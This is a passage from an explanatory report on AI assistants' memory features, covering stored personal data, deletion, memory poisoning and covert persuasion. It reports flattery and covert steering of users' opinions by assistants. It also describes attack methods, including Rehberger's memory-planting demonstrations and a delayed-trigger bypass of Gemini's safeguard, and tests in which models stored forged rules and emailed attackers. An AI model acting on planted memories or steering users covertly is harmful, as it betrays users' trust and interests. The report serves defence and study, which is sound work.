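Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same pattern in a larger and quite different group. They examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found no request behind 95% of them. They searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and allowed for misspellings.

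The paper, which focuses on health, reports health information in 41% of the updates. Of those, 62% mainly gave the user's age, gender or occupation. The 41% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's risk scores. The scoring rules reserve the lowest score for material with no personal health data, and 5,760 of the 7,051 updates received it. By that measure, only 1,291 updates, or 18%, contained any. About 3.6% scored as high or extreme risk, including entries about treatment for opioid addiction and severe depression.

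Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns passing complaints into lasting traits, and their examples support this. One entry describes a user's cough and evening fever in the present tense, as though they were permanent. Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest material, but their figures don't show that. High and extreme risks made up about 3.6% of both conversations and memory updates. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory.

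Both studies examined the old saved memories. Most of what is known about the new system comes from OpenAI, and nobody has published a comparable count for it. One experiment hints at what a system that draws on more of a user's conversations might collect. In the conversations where the old system had saved something, it did so after about one message in eleven. Dash and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate it and had them write a memory for every message. The share of entries with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%, and the share with psychological content from 52% to between 55% and 59%. A system that saved this often would store many more entries, with a similar mix of content. Dreaming may select quite different information, since it works across conversations and drops what it classes as no longer useful.

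The studies may be hard to repeat on the new system. Both relied on memory entries in users' exported data, and Zaman and Hoque report that, to the best of their knowledge, ChatGPT's current export no longer contains these entries. If they are right, a user who wants to check what ChatGPT has stored has to start from a summary that OpenAI describes as partial.

### Claude, Gemini and an office account

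According to Syracuse University, Claude gained memory for all users in March 2026, in the form of a running summary. In August, Anthropic replaced the summary with short files, one for each topic, which Claude adds to during chats. In *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic promises that users can read, edit or delete every file.

Anthropic also limits what Claude may store. By default, Claude does not save topics such as health, religion or politics. A user who wants it to remember her gluten allergy can switch sensitive topics on, and she then sees a notice each time Claude saves one. Claude never stores government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if she asks. These limits are stricter than OpenAI's earlier policy, but the ChatGPT studies give a reason to test whether assistants follow such rules. Anthropic states that its data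 exports include memory, which would make a test possible, but Zaman and Hoque found no memory field when they tried an export.

Gemini, Google's assistant, can use past chats and other Google apps. Google turned on learning from past chats by default when it brought the feature to Canada. Users must opt in to connect Gmail, Photos or YouTube, according to Google's help page on Personal Intelligence, the feature that uses those apps. In November 2026 Google added a memory summary, which sorts details under headings such as relationships and work. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it includes a history of changes. Google officially offers the summary only to adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere.

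Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, asked Gemini in Afrikaans to remember two cats, and the fact appeared in the summary in English. So the summary does not simply reproduce the user's own words. After Ellis told Gemini to remove the fact, it could no longer answer how many cats there were, but it did recall that Ellis had changed something about cats.

The rules differ again when an employer pays for the account. The table compares the two personal products with Claude's current memory on its Team and Enterprise plans. An "owner" on those plans is someone who administers the account for the organization.

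| | Claude, personal | Gemini, personal | Claude, workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | On, with sensitive topics off | Learning from past chats on, at least at its Canadian launch; other apps opt-in | Off until an owner allows it; sensitive topics need a further choice by the owner and the user |
| Visibility | Every topic file appears in settings | A generated summary with a history of changes, where available | The user sees her files; owners can't open them in settings, but administrators can export them |
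| Editing | The user edits a file or tells Claude what to change | The user edits the summary or types an instruction | The user edits her files, and the audit log does not record her edits |
| Deletion | File by file, or a reset that erases everything | No single delete button; the user edits the summary, or turns memory off and deletes her chats and activity | The user deletes files; an owner who turns memory off erases everyone's |

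Personal accounts usually have memory on from the start, while organizations have to turn it on. OpenAI, for example, leaves its new memory feature off by default in its healthcare product and in enterprise workspaces for regulated industries. It also tells customers not to enter patients' health information when using the feature, because its agreement on health data does not cover it. Organizations have lawyers and compliance staff to weigh whether to turn memory on, but for most individuals the provider has already made that choice. Whether leaving the setting alone amounts to consent is a separate question.

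Two of the workplace rules matter for security. Claude's audit log leaves out individual edits, so an investigator couldn't use it to find out when an entry about a supplier changed. And if an owner turns memory off for the organization, Claude immediately and permanently deletes everyone's entries. An employee who relies on the assistant as heavily as the consultant does could lose months of stored context because of a decision she had no part in.

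### What deletion removes

Deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete what the assistant learned from it. ChatGPT has stored saved memories separately from chats since OpenAI introduced them in 2024 (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*), so a memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. Claude's earlier memory summary dropped information from deleted conversations within 24 hours. Anthropic has since replaced that summary with topic files, which are easier to inspect but remain until the user deletes them separately.

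Deleting only the memory can fail too. If the consultant deletes the saved memory of what she told ChatGPT about the finance director but keeps the conversation, the information is still in her chat history. OpenAI therefore advises users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and then to remove it from the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but does not delete the source, so someone who relied on it could wrongly believe that the information was gone.

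Switching memory off has similar limits. Her old chats remain, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if she switches memory back on. Claude, by contrast, keeps its existing files when memory is paused but does not add anything from conversations that took place during the pause. Google tells Gemini users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect any app that holds the information, because Gemini could find it again in any chat or app that remained. Deleting an email from Gmail may take days to affect Gemini's answers.

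Providers also keep some data for a time after users delete it or turn off the setting that saves it. OpenAI may hold logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If a user turns off ChatGPT's access to her chat history, OpenAI schedules what it learned from that history for deletion within 30 days. Google keeps Gemini conversations for up to 72 hours even when the user has turned off Keep Activity, the setting that saves her chats. Human reviewers read some Gemini conversations, and those can remain for up to three years after the user deletes her activity, according to Google's privacy notice as quoted by Notebookcheck. Google disconnects these chats from her account before reviewers see them, but this protects the consultant less than most people because her notes could identify her client even without her name.

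If a user never wants a conversation in memory, it is easier to keep it out from the start than to remove it later. ChatGPT's temporary chats and Claude's incognito chats do not create memories. A ChatGPT temporary chat can still use existing memories unless she chooses the unpersonalized version before she starts. Saving the chat turns it into an ordinary one that memory can use. On a workplace account, Claude's incognito chats stay out of her history and memory, but the organization keeps them for at least 30 days and its owners can export them.

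## Can outsiders tamper with an assistant's memory?

Outsiders can change what an assistant remembers without breaking into the provider's computers, because the assistant reads text that outsiders wrote. The provider's rules, the user's question, her stored memories and any web page or file she asks about all reach the language model as one stream of text. The model can't reliably tell which parts are instructions and which are material to work on. Outsiders can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding text in a web page, email or file so that the assistant mistakes it for an instruction.

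Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content into an assistant's memory so that it affects later conversations. If an assistant has no memory, injected text is gone when the conversation ends. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary injection has to be in front of the model every time it takes effect, while a poisoned memory has to get in only once. By the time that memory affects a conversation, the user may have forgotten the document it came from.

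### One false note, from brochure to recommendation

Suppose the false note about the cheaper supplier came from a PDF brochure on hospital purchasing, which a sales agent for the more expensive supplier sent to the consultant. She asks her assistant to summarize it and never notices a passage saying that the hospital group ruled out the cheaper supplier in March. The assistant reads the passage and stores a note about it. When she later asks where the bids stand, software retrieves the note and the model leaves the cheaper supplier out of its answer. The attack works only if the assistant reads, stores, retrieves and uses the false claim.

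An outsider could tamper with an assistant's memory using a passage that tells it to remember something, or just a plain false statement, since many assistants save whatever looks useful. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested such false statements and argues that existing defences miss them because those defences deal with hidden instructions, which these statements don't contain.

The sales agent knows who the consultant's client is, which most attackers would not know. But a stranger could plant something more general, such as praise for a company, in many assistants and wait for someone to ask a relevant question.

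### Rehberger's demonstrations

In May 2024, a month after ChatGPT's memory launched, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a website could plant false memories in it. OpenAI closed the report, classing the problem as a model safety issue and not a security concern. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the stronger demonstration Rehberger then built, in which a planted memory made the ChatGPT app for Mac send everything the user typed, and every reply, to a server he controlled. The app kept doing this in new conversations. In September 2024 OpenAI stopped the app from sending data out this way, but websites could still plant memories.

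When Rehberger tested Google's Gemini, it generally did not use sensitive tools, apparently including its memory, while handling untrusted text. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red, 2025) describes how he got around this protection with a document that told Gemini to save details about the user only after the user gave an ordinary reply such as "yes". Gemini then treated the request as the user's own and recorded that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

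Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. In a statement to Ars Technica, quoted by Fudzilla, it said that an attacker had to trick someone into summarizing a malicious document, and that Gemini's memory had a limited effect on a session. Gemini also notified users when it saved a memory, so they could remove a false one. Google's reasoning was fair for an optional feature in a paid product, but it applies poorly to the consultant, because her job includes summarizing documents from people with something to sell and she uses her assistant's memory every day.

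### Businesses that ask assistants to remember them

Microsoft (2026) reported that ordinary companies were trying to do the same thing for marketing. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Microsoft reviewed links in email over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for making the buttons was advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

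Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many assistants stored the entries. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several earlier reports about its own assistant, Copilot. So the findings are good evidence that the motive exists and that the method is easy, but they don't show how many people's assistants have poisoned memories.

The buttons also get around the obvious defence of programming an assistant to obey the user and distrust documents, because a request from one of these buttons arrives as though the user had typed it. The tampering is also hard for the consultant to recognize. If she found an entry in her assistant's memory listing a software company as a trusted source, she might assume she had once said so.

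Microsoft advises users to check where such links lead, to read their stored memories and to delete any they don't recognize. It advises companies to search their email for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Reading stored memories works best when the assistant shows all of them, but ChatGPT's current memory summary is incomplete.

### How often planted notes work in tests

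In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured storage, retrieval and use separately. They tested six models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They added hostile passages to 700 realistic documents, such as news articles and legal filings, and asked each model to work with the documents. Some passages aimed to plant a false preference or belief, and others aimed to change what the assistant would do with tools such as email. Later conversations didn't include the document, so it could affect them only through the assistant's memory. The ranges below run from the most resistant model to the least.

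| | False preferences and beliefs | Actions with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Stored, when the model writes its own memories | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| Stored, when a separate program writes them | 14–86% | 5.5–82.5% |
| Retrieved for a related question | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 3–8% | 13–18% |
| Used once retrieved, related question | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| Used once retrieved, unrelated question | 0–6% | 6–17% |
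| All steps together, related question | 41–74% | 3–66% |
| All steps together, unrelated question | 0–1% | 0–5% |

Whether the software retrieves the false note depends most on what the consultant later asks about. It very probably will if she asks about the bids, but almost never will if she asks for help with a train booking. This limits the damage, but it also means the note turns up when she is making the decision it was meant to influence.

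How often assistants store planted memories depends heavily on the attacker's effort. Pulipaka and colleagues used one model to write hostile passages and another to criticize the failures, repeating this until they had a passage that worked in many documents. GPT-5.5 stored the planted preference or belief 99.8% of the time with that passage and 4.2% of the time with a simpler one from earlier research. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model and often refused openly. The surrounding software mattered too, because GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

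Dash, Ge and colleagues compared two assistants, OpenClaw and HERMES, that ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Across 3,240 test cases, OpenClaw stored the planted content 34% of the time and HERMES 67%. Stored entries affected a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. HERMES is easier to poison because it saves more freely and puts its memories into every new session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model runs a search. The gap was widest for plain false facts, the kind in the consultant's brochure. For these, multiplying the storage rate by the rate of later effects gives an overall success rate of about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES.

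More accurate models aren't necessarily safer. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 1,227 test cases on ten models and found that, with no defence, planted memories produced the attacker's answer 63% of the time on average. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the ten on ordinary questions but also the most often corrupted, at 67%.

### Why a stored note may do nothing

A stored entry has no effect unless the software retrieves it. Some attacks are especially likely to fail this way because they split a false claim into several harmless-looking entries. One entry might say that the hospital group now requires a certain certificate, and another that the cheaper supplier lacks it. Neither has much effect unless the software retrieves both for the same question. When Gao and colleagues screened entries before storage, 39% of these split attacks got into memory, but the software never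 retrieved their entries together.

The way an assistant stores a planted note can also weaken it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) compared five memory systems and found that planted content got into one of them, Mem0, in about 61% of attempts. The paper's explanation is that Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from a session, which may drop part of the planted text. But when the researchers tailored the text to the memory system, the figure rose to 77%.

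A note can also have no effect until someone asks for the kind of task it affects. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) gave 29 versions of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models a forged company memo requiring staff to copy all outgoing email to an outside address. Three sessions later, Leong asked each model to review its stored policies and draft a status email. Seven versions sent email to the attacker in at least nine runs out of ten, and eleven more did so in some runs. GPT-5.4 stored the rule in all 40 runs but never sent the attacker anything in this test, which asked only for a draft and supplied no news to put in it. When Leong supplied the content and asked the model to send the email, it sent the attacker a copy in all 20 runs.

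Every time Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 recorded the attacker's address, the entry was a security warning about it, which was more useful than what other models stored. A count of saved entries alone would not have shown this difference.

### What the rates say about real risk

Laboratory rates can overstate the danger because the tests ensure that the assistant encounters the hostile text. In Leong's tests, the document store held only three files, two of them hostile, and the first task told the model to save any compliance rules it found. The email tools were simulated. Pulipaka and colleagues tried attacks on the live websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts and Kimi in 22 of 25. But they chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that the danger exists outside the laboratory but don't measure how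 common it is. They also ran these tests before OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT's current memory system, which may behave differently.

Tests can understate the danger too. In an earlier version of Leong's study, a faulty memory tool saved only a label and discarded the forged rule. GPT-5.1 never sent email to the attacker in ten runs with the fault, but did so in all ten runs without it. In another early test, 21 models looked safe in all 210 runs because the hostile document wasn't in the store they searched.

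Most tests also measure only one later conversation, while a real note can stay in memory for months. On OpenClaw, a stored false fact affected the later session about 6% of the time. If the note had an independent 6% chance of affecting each conversation, it would have about a 71% chance of affecting at least one of the consultant's next 20 conversations about the bids. Real conversations aren't independent, since a note that fails to come up once may keep failing, but the rate for a single conversation can still understate the risk over months.

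None of this research shows how likely a particular person's assistant is to have a planted memory. The consultant's risk depends mostly on whether anyone has a reason to target her, and a supplier bidding for a hospital contract has one.

### Keeping a false note out

One defence is to scan incoming text for hidden instructions. Dash, Ge and colleagues tested four scanners built to detect prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks that left visible signs, such as an explicit command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. It also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. Retraining the scanners on memory attacks helped little. A scanner might find an instruction in the brochure, but it could easily miss a false claim such as "the hospital group ruled out the cheaper supplier in March", because the consultant wants her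 assistant to remember sentences like that when they are true.

*SMSR* (Tarun Sharma, 2026) makes this argument formally. If a filter decides whether to use a memory based only on its content and the user's question, it can't guarantee protection against an attacker who can always write a fluent false sentence close enough in meaning to the question. The filter may still stop most attacks in practice, but an attacker who adapts to it may get through.

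Providers can also keep untrusted text away from memory writing. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a light version, in which software put markers around outside text and told the model not to form memories from it. This cut the rate at which models stored false preferences and beliefs to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to under 5% for GPT-5.5. The rate was still 70% for GPT-5.4 and 79% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because the markers work only if the model obeys the instruction. A different defence, a carefully tuned set of warnings, cut Kimi K2.6's rate to 6%, but the rate went back up to 65% when the researchers let the attack adapt to those warnings.

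Software could enforce a stricter rule by blocking writes to memory whenever outside text is present. Gemini had a similar protection, which Rehberger defeated by waiting for the user's next message, so the block would have to last for the rest of the conversation. It would also stop the assistant from saving much of what the consultant wants it to remember, because that information comes from her clients' emails and reports, which are outside text.

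Rehberger recommends that assistants ask the user before saving a memory. If the assistant asked to save "the client ruled out the cheaper supplier", the consultant could catch the false note while the brochure was still open. Asking would also expose a "Summarize with AI" button that tried to list its owner as a trusted source. But ChatGPT's old memory saved almost all of its entries without being asked to. If an assistant sought approval for each one, many users would soon approve them without reading, much as people in experiments accepted an assistant's wrong answers. Each request would deserve more attention if the assistant asked only when the conversation contained outside text, and named the document. None of the experiments here measured how many false notes users would catch.

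Checking each new entry for consistency before storing it did better in tests. Gao and colleagues found that this cut the share of corrupted answers from 63% to 20%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell by less than one percentage point. Several defences together cut it to 11%, with a similar loss of accuracy. The check reduced corruption from a single harmful entry from 45% to 5%, but 28% of answers were still corrupted when entries looked harmless until a particular task came up. In the consultant's case, the false note would stand out if the assistant's memory already mentioned that the cheaper supplier was still in the running after March, but the note would contradict nothing if the memory held no record of the March meeting.

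### Limiting a note that gets in

Recording where each memory came from would help the consultant most directly. If an answer cited "a PDF from the other bidder's sales agent," she would be suspicious at once. But the record is easy to lose. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an assistant that combines or summarizes old memories can drop their source while keeping their content, so a stranger's claim looks like the assistant's own knowledge. The paper proposes storing the source where the model can't rewrite it and checking it before the assistant acts. The assistant could then use a memory from an outside document to answer a question, but not as authorization to email a new address. This restriction would stop the attack in Leong's tests more readily than the one on the consultant, who makes the mistake herself after reading a false summary.

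Software can also consider a memory's source when ranking it, so that it retrieves less from untrusted documents. *Utility Under Attack* reports that when the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score of every untrusted memory, none of the memories needed to answer 120 questions ranked high enough to be retrieved, and accuracy fell to about 4%. They suggest reserving limited space for untrusted memories instead, but have not built such a system.

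Sharma's defence counts as certified filtering because it offers a mathematical guarantee. When the assistant saves an entry, software attaches a code computed with a secret key, and it later ignores any entry without a valid code. In Sharma's tests, this cut the success rate of entries that someone had written directly into the database from at least 93% to zero. It would not help against the brochure, because the consultant's own assistant saved that note and the software would have given it a valid code.

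The other part handles such notes by random sampling and voting. Suppose a search finds 20 memories relevant to the consultant's question, and one of them is false. The software picks five at random, has the model answer from those, and does this five times. It then returns the answer that wins the most votes, counting answers with the same meaning together. Each sample has a one in four chance of including the false note. For the false answer to have a majority, at least three of the five samples must include it, and the probability of that is

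10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104.

So the attack succeeds at most 10.4% of the time, even if the model treats the false note as true whenever it receives it. Sharma measured a success rate of 8.0% over 450 trials. A rival method compares the model's answer based on memory with its answer without memory. It offers no guarantee, but it did at least as well in the same test, where the attack succeeded 3.8% of the time.

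The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker plants more notes. The limit rises to 40% with two false notes among the 20 memories, and to 68% with three. In a smaller store, with ten genuine entries and three planted ones, the attack succeeded 93% of the time. The full defence also cut accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%, and it needs five model runs for each question. Accuracy might fall further for the consultant, because a true fact that she mentioned only once would be missing from three samples in four, just like a false note, and the sampling can't distinguish between them.

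The bluntest defence is to stop the model from recalling any stored entries. Of the six defences Leong tested on nine freely downloadable models, only this one worked reliably, and it stopped the attack completely on eight of them. It also removes most of the benefit of having a memory. In further tests on other models, the defence failed on three, which found the forged memo in the document store and read the rule again. The consultant would therefore need to delete the brochure as well as the false note.

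## Can an assistant change what its user believes without the user noticing?

Even if nobody has planted anything in the consultant's assistant and every note in its memory is accurate, the provider could still influence her through the answers its model writes from those notes. So could an operator, a business that builds a product on a provider's model and gives the model its own instructions. In experiments, assistants with hidden instructions have shifted people's opinions and changed which products they picked, and most did not notice. The shifts in opinion were mostly modest, and the experiments did not follow anyone through months of everyday use.

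### Open persuasion, manipulation and covert steering

If the assistant tells the consultant that it would choose the more expensive supplier and explains why, it is persuading her openly. She knows what it is arguing for and can reject the argument. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but most accounts involve influencing someone by exploiting a weakness in their reasoning or by bypassing their reasoning altogether. The assistant would be manipulating the consultant if it kept bringing up her fear of losing the client. Covert steering means influencing a user's beliefs or choices through an assistant in a way she does not notice or that nobody told her about.

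Manipulation can be obvious to its target, as a guilt trip often is, but an assistant can also steer a user covertly with only true statements, if someone has selected them for a purpose the user doesn't know about. The steering may also be unintended, because a model can pick up a slant from the text it learned from. European law bans some manipulative uses of AI, and some providers' written rules for their models forbid manipulation. But if every sentence in a summary is true, checking them one at a time won't reveal a slant.

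An assistant could steer the consultant in several ways. It could leave the cheaper supplier's new price out of a summary, or call a three-week delay "serious" for one supplier and "brief" for the other. When she writes, it could suggest the first argument, so that she starts from its idea. It could make her surer of a hunch by agreeing with it. It could also ask her what the client thinks about reliability but never ask about cost.

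### Writing with a slanted assistant

The first substantial evidence came from a tool that finishes people's sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, running on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers gave it hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society in one group and bad in the other. When a participant argued strongly for the opposite side, the model tended to switch to that side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence.

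People who used the positive assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the negative assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Some of this was convenience, since the assistant influenced people who wrote quickly more. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and only 11.5% of their sentences came entirely from the assistant. Their opinions shifted too. In a later survey, 45% of those who had used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which researchers usually call small.

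Most participants didn't notice the slant. Among those who already leaned the assistant's way, 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who leaned the other way. These groups are approximate because the researchers asked about earlier opinions only after the writing task, and the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments, which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published in Science Advances in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. One group received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favored testing, one read a list of the model's arguments before writing, and one had no help. People who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position,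 on a five-point scale, than those without help. The suggestions also had more effect than the list, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift. Roughly 30% of the people who received suggestions accepted none of the words, and their opinions shifted too.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, which fixed the weakness in the 2023 study. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a slanted assistant, this time running on GPT-4, shifted from their earlier opinions toward its slant, while those who wrote alone did not shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and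 balanced".

The researchers told some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others right afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, a member of the team, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

The experiments weren't designed to show why warnings fail, but *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It describes how people who write with AI suggestions stop searching their memory for ideas and start evaluating and elaborating on the ones on the screen. A warning might make a writer more skeptical of a suggestion, but she would still be thinking about its subject. Suppose the consultant types "The cheaper supplier" and the assistant offers "has a history of late deliveries". She may delete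 the phrase and still write her next paragraph about deliveries. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

These results are limited evidence about her. The researchers deliberately gave the assistants a strong slant, and they measured opinions soon after the writing, so the shifts may not have lasted. Jakesch and colleagues also picked a topic on which few people have firm views, and a consultant who has studied both bids for weeks may be harder to persuade. But she uses her assistant every day, while the participants used theirs for a few minutes, so the effect on her may also be larger.

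### What makes an assistant persuasive

Other experiments have tested assistants that argue for a position. This is closer to open persuasion, since users can see the arguments and judge them, but it shows which methods would help someone who wanted to steer people. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models instructed to win them over to one side of a political issue. The study covered 707 issues.

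Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible raised agreement by 8.3 points relative to a comparison group. Models told to focus on facts and evidence raised it by 10.6 points, the most of the eight strategies tested. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims a model made mattered most, and each additional claim was associated with an increase in agreement of about 0.3 points.

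The claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. A fact-checking model rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its accuracy fell and its persuasiveness did not rise. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. Users could find some of them by checking, but many people accept an assistant's answers unchecked.

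Memory seems to matter much less. The researchers tried several ways of giving models information about the person they were talking to, including that person's opinion, the reasons for it, and facts such as age and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. These results are evidence against the fear that an assistant influences its user mainly through memory. They aren't conclusive, because the models had only a short profile of each person, while the consultant's assistant has her diary. Memory could also help someone steer her in ways these experiments didn't test, for instance by revealing which decision she is about to make.

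Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more. The models' advantage came from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. In a separate test, models raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did.

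These results are less alarming for two reasons. When the researchers in the 2025 study asked some participants again a month later, only 36% to 42% of the original shift remained, though a lasting shift of a few points from one conversation is still considerable. The researchers also doubted that many people would sit through long political arguments with an AI unless they were paid to. The consultant spends hours with her assistant, but on work, and she would probably notice if it began arguing about immigration.

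Persuasiveness also has good uses. The 2026 paper cites experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which it talked people into them. An assistant that supplies many relevant facts may simply be informing its user, and someone who changes her mind for that reason hasn't been wronged. But a user who notices her opinion change can't easily tell which facts the assistant left out.

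### Flattery, and what memory adds to it

An assistant can also influence its user by agreeing with her or flattering her too much, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy strengthens whatever the user already thinks, so it doesn't push every user toward the same view. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested models on posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When human readers had judged that the writer was in the wrong, models still sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The paper also found that people who discussed a conflict of their own with a flattering model were less willing to repair that conflict than people whose model didn't flatter them.

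Flattery can also keep people from discovering that they are wrong. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. Of those given random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among those who worked with an ordinary GPT model. The paper's explanation is that an agreeable assistant gives people examples that fit their guess, so they become more certain without learning anything about the alternatives.

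Memory gives the assistant more of the user's opinions to agree with. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American college students for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, and had five models give personal advice with and without this history. A summary of the user, similar to an assistant's memory, increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

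In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran a larger test that separated deserved from undeserved agreement. They gave 14 models nearly 3,300 messages from invented users, many containing claims that needed correction. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message made all 14 models more likely to agree when they shouldn't, by seven percentage points on average. Someone else's profile had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between person and claim. The effect of the user's own profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message, which suggests that it matters where an assistant places its memories.

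The way software stores memories can make this much worse. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) created conversations in which a user stated a misconception, then asked models a related question. They counted how often a model gave the user's wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without any history. Given the full conversation, GPT-5.2 did this on 5.7% of moral questions. Given only the entries that the memory system Mem0 had extracted from the conversation, it did so on 41.2%. On science questions the figures were 1.1% and 3.5%, so the danger is far greater when the answer is a matter of judgment.

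This probably happens because the extraction keeps the user's opinion and drops the assistant's reply. Suppose the consultant says that long contracts always save hospitals money, and the assistant explains why they often don't. Mem0 might store only that she believes long contracts save money. When the researchers made the original assistant more critical of the user's mistake, the rate with Mem0 barely changed. But when the user admitted the mistake, the rate fell from about 42% to 7%, because the memory then included the change of mind. Stored opinions also helped when they were right, leading models to correct their answers to between 72% and 87% of the moral questions they had previously got wrong.

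These were separate memory products connected to models, so ChatGPT's or Claude's own memory may behave differently. But the result qualifies the reassuring finding that knowing about a user adds little to an assistant's power to persuade her of a new position. That knowledge can still make the assistant much less likely to talk her out of a position she already holds.

Whether flattery distorts decisions is less clear. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI flattered them, producing 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, among participants who talked to the AI, those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer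 together than those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82% had expected the participants who talked to the AI to end up further apart.

A deliberately more flattering version brought people together less, but it didn't push them further apart than having no AI. Participants also found it less useful and enjoyed it less, which is some evidence against the idea that providers must flatter users to keep them. But in real Claude conversations, users gave more approval than average to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs. People may dislike obvious flattery but still like agreement that they take for a fair judgment.

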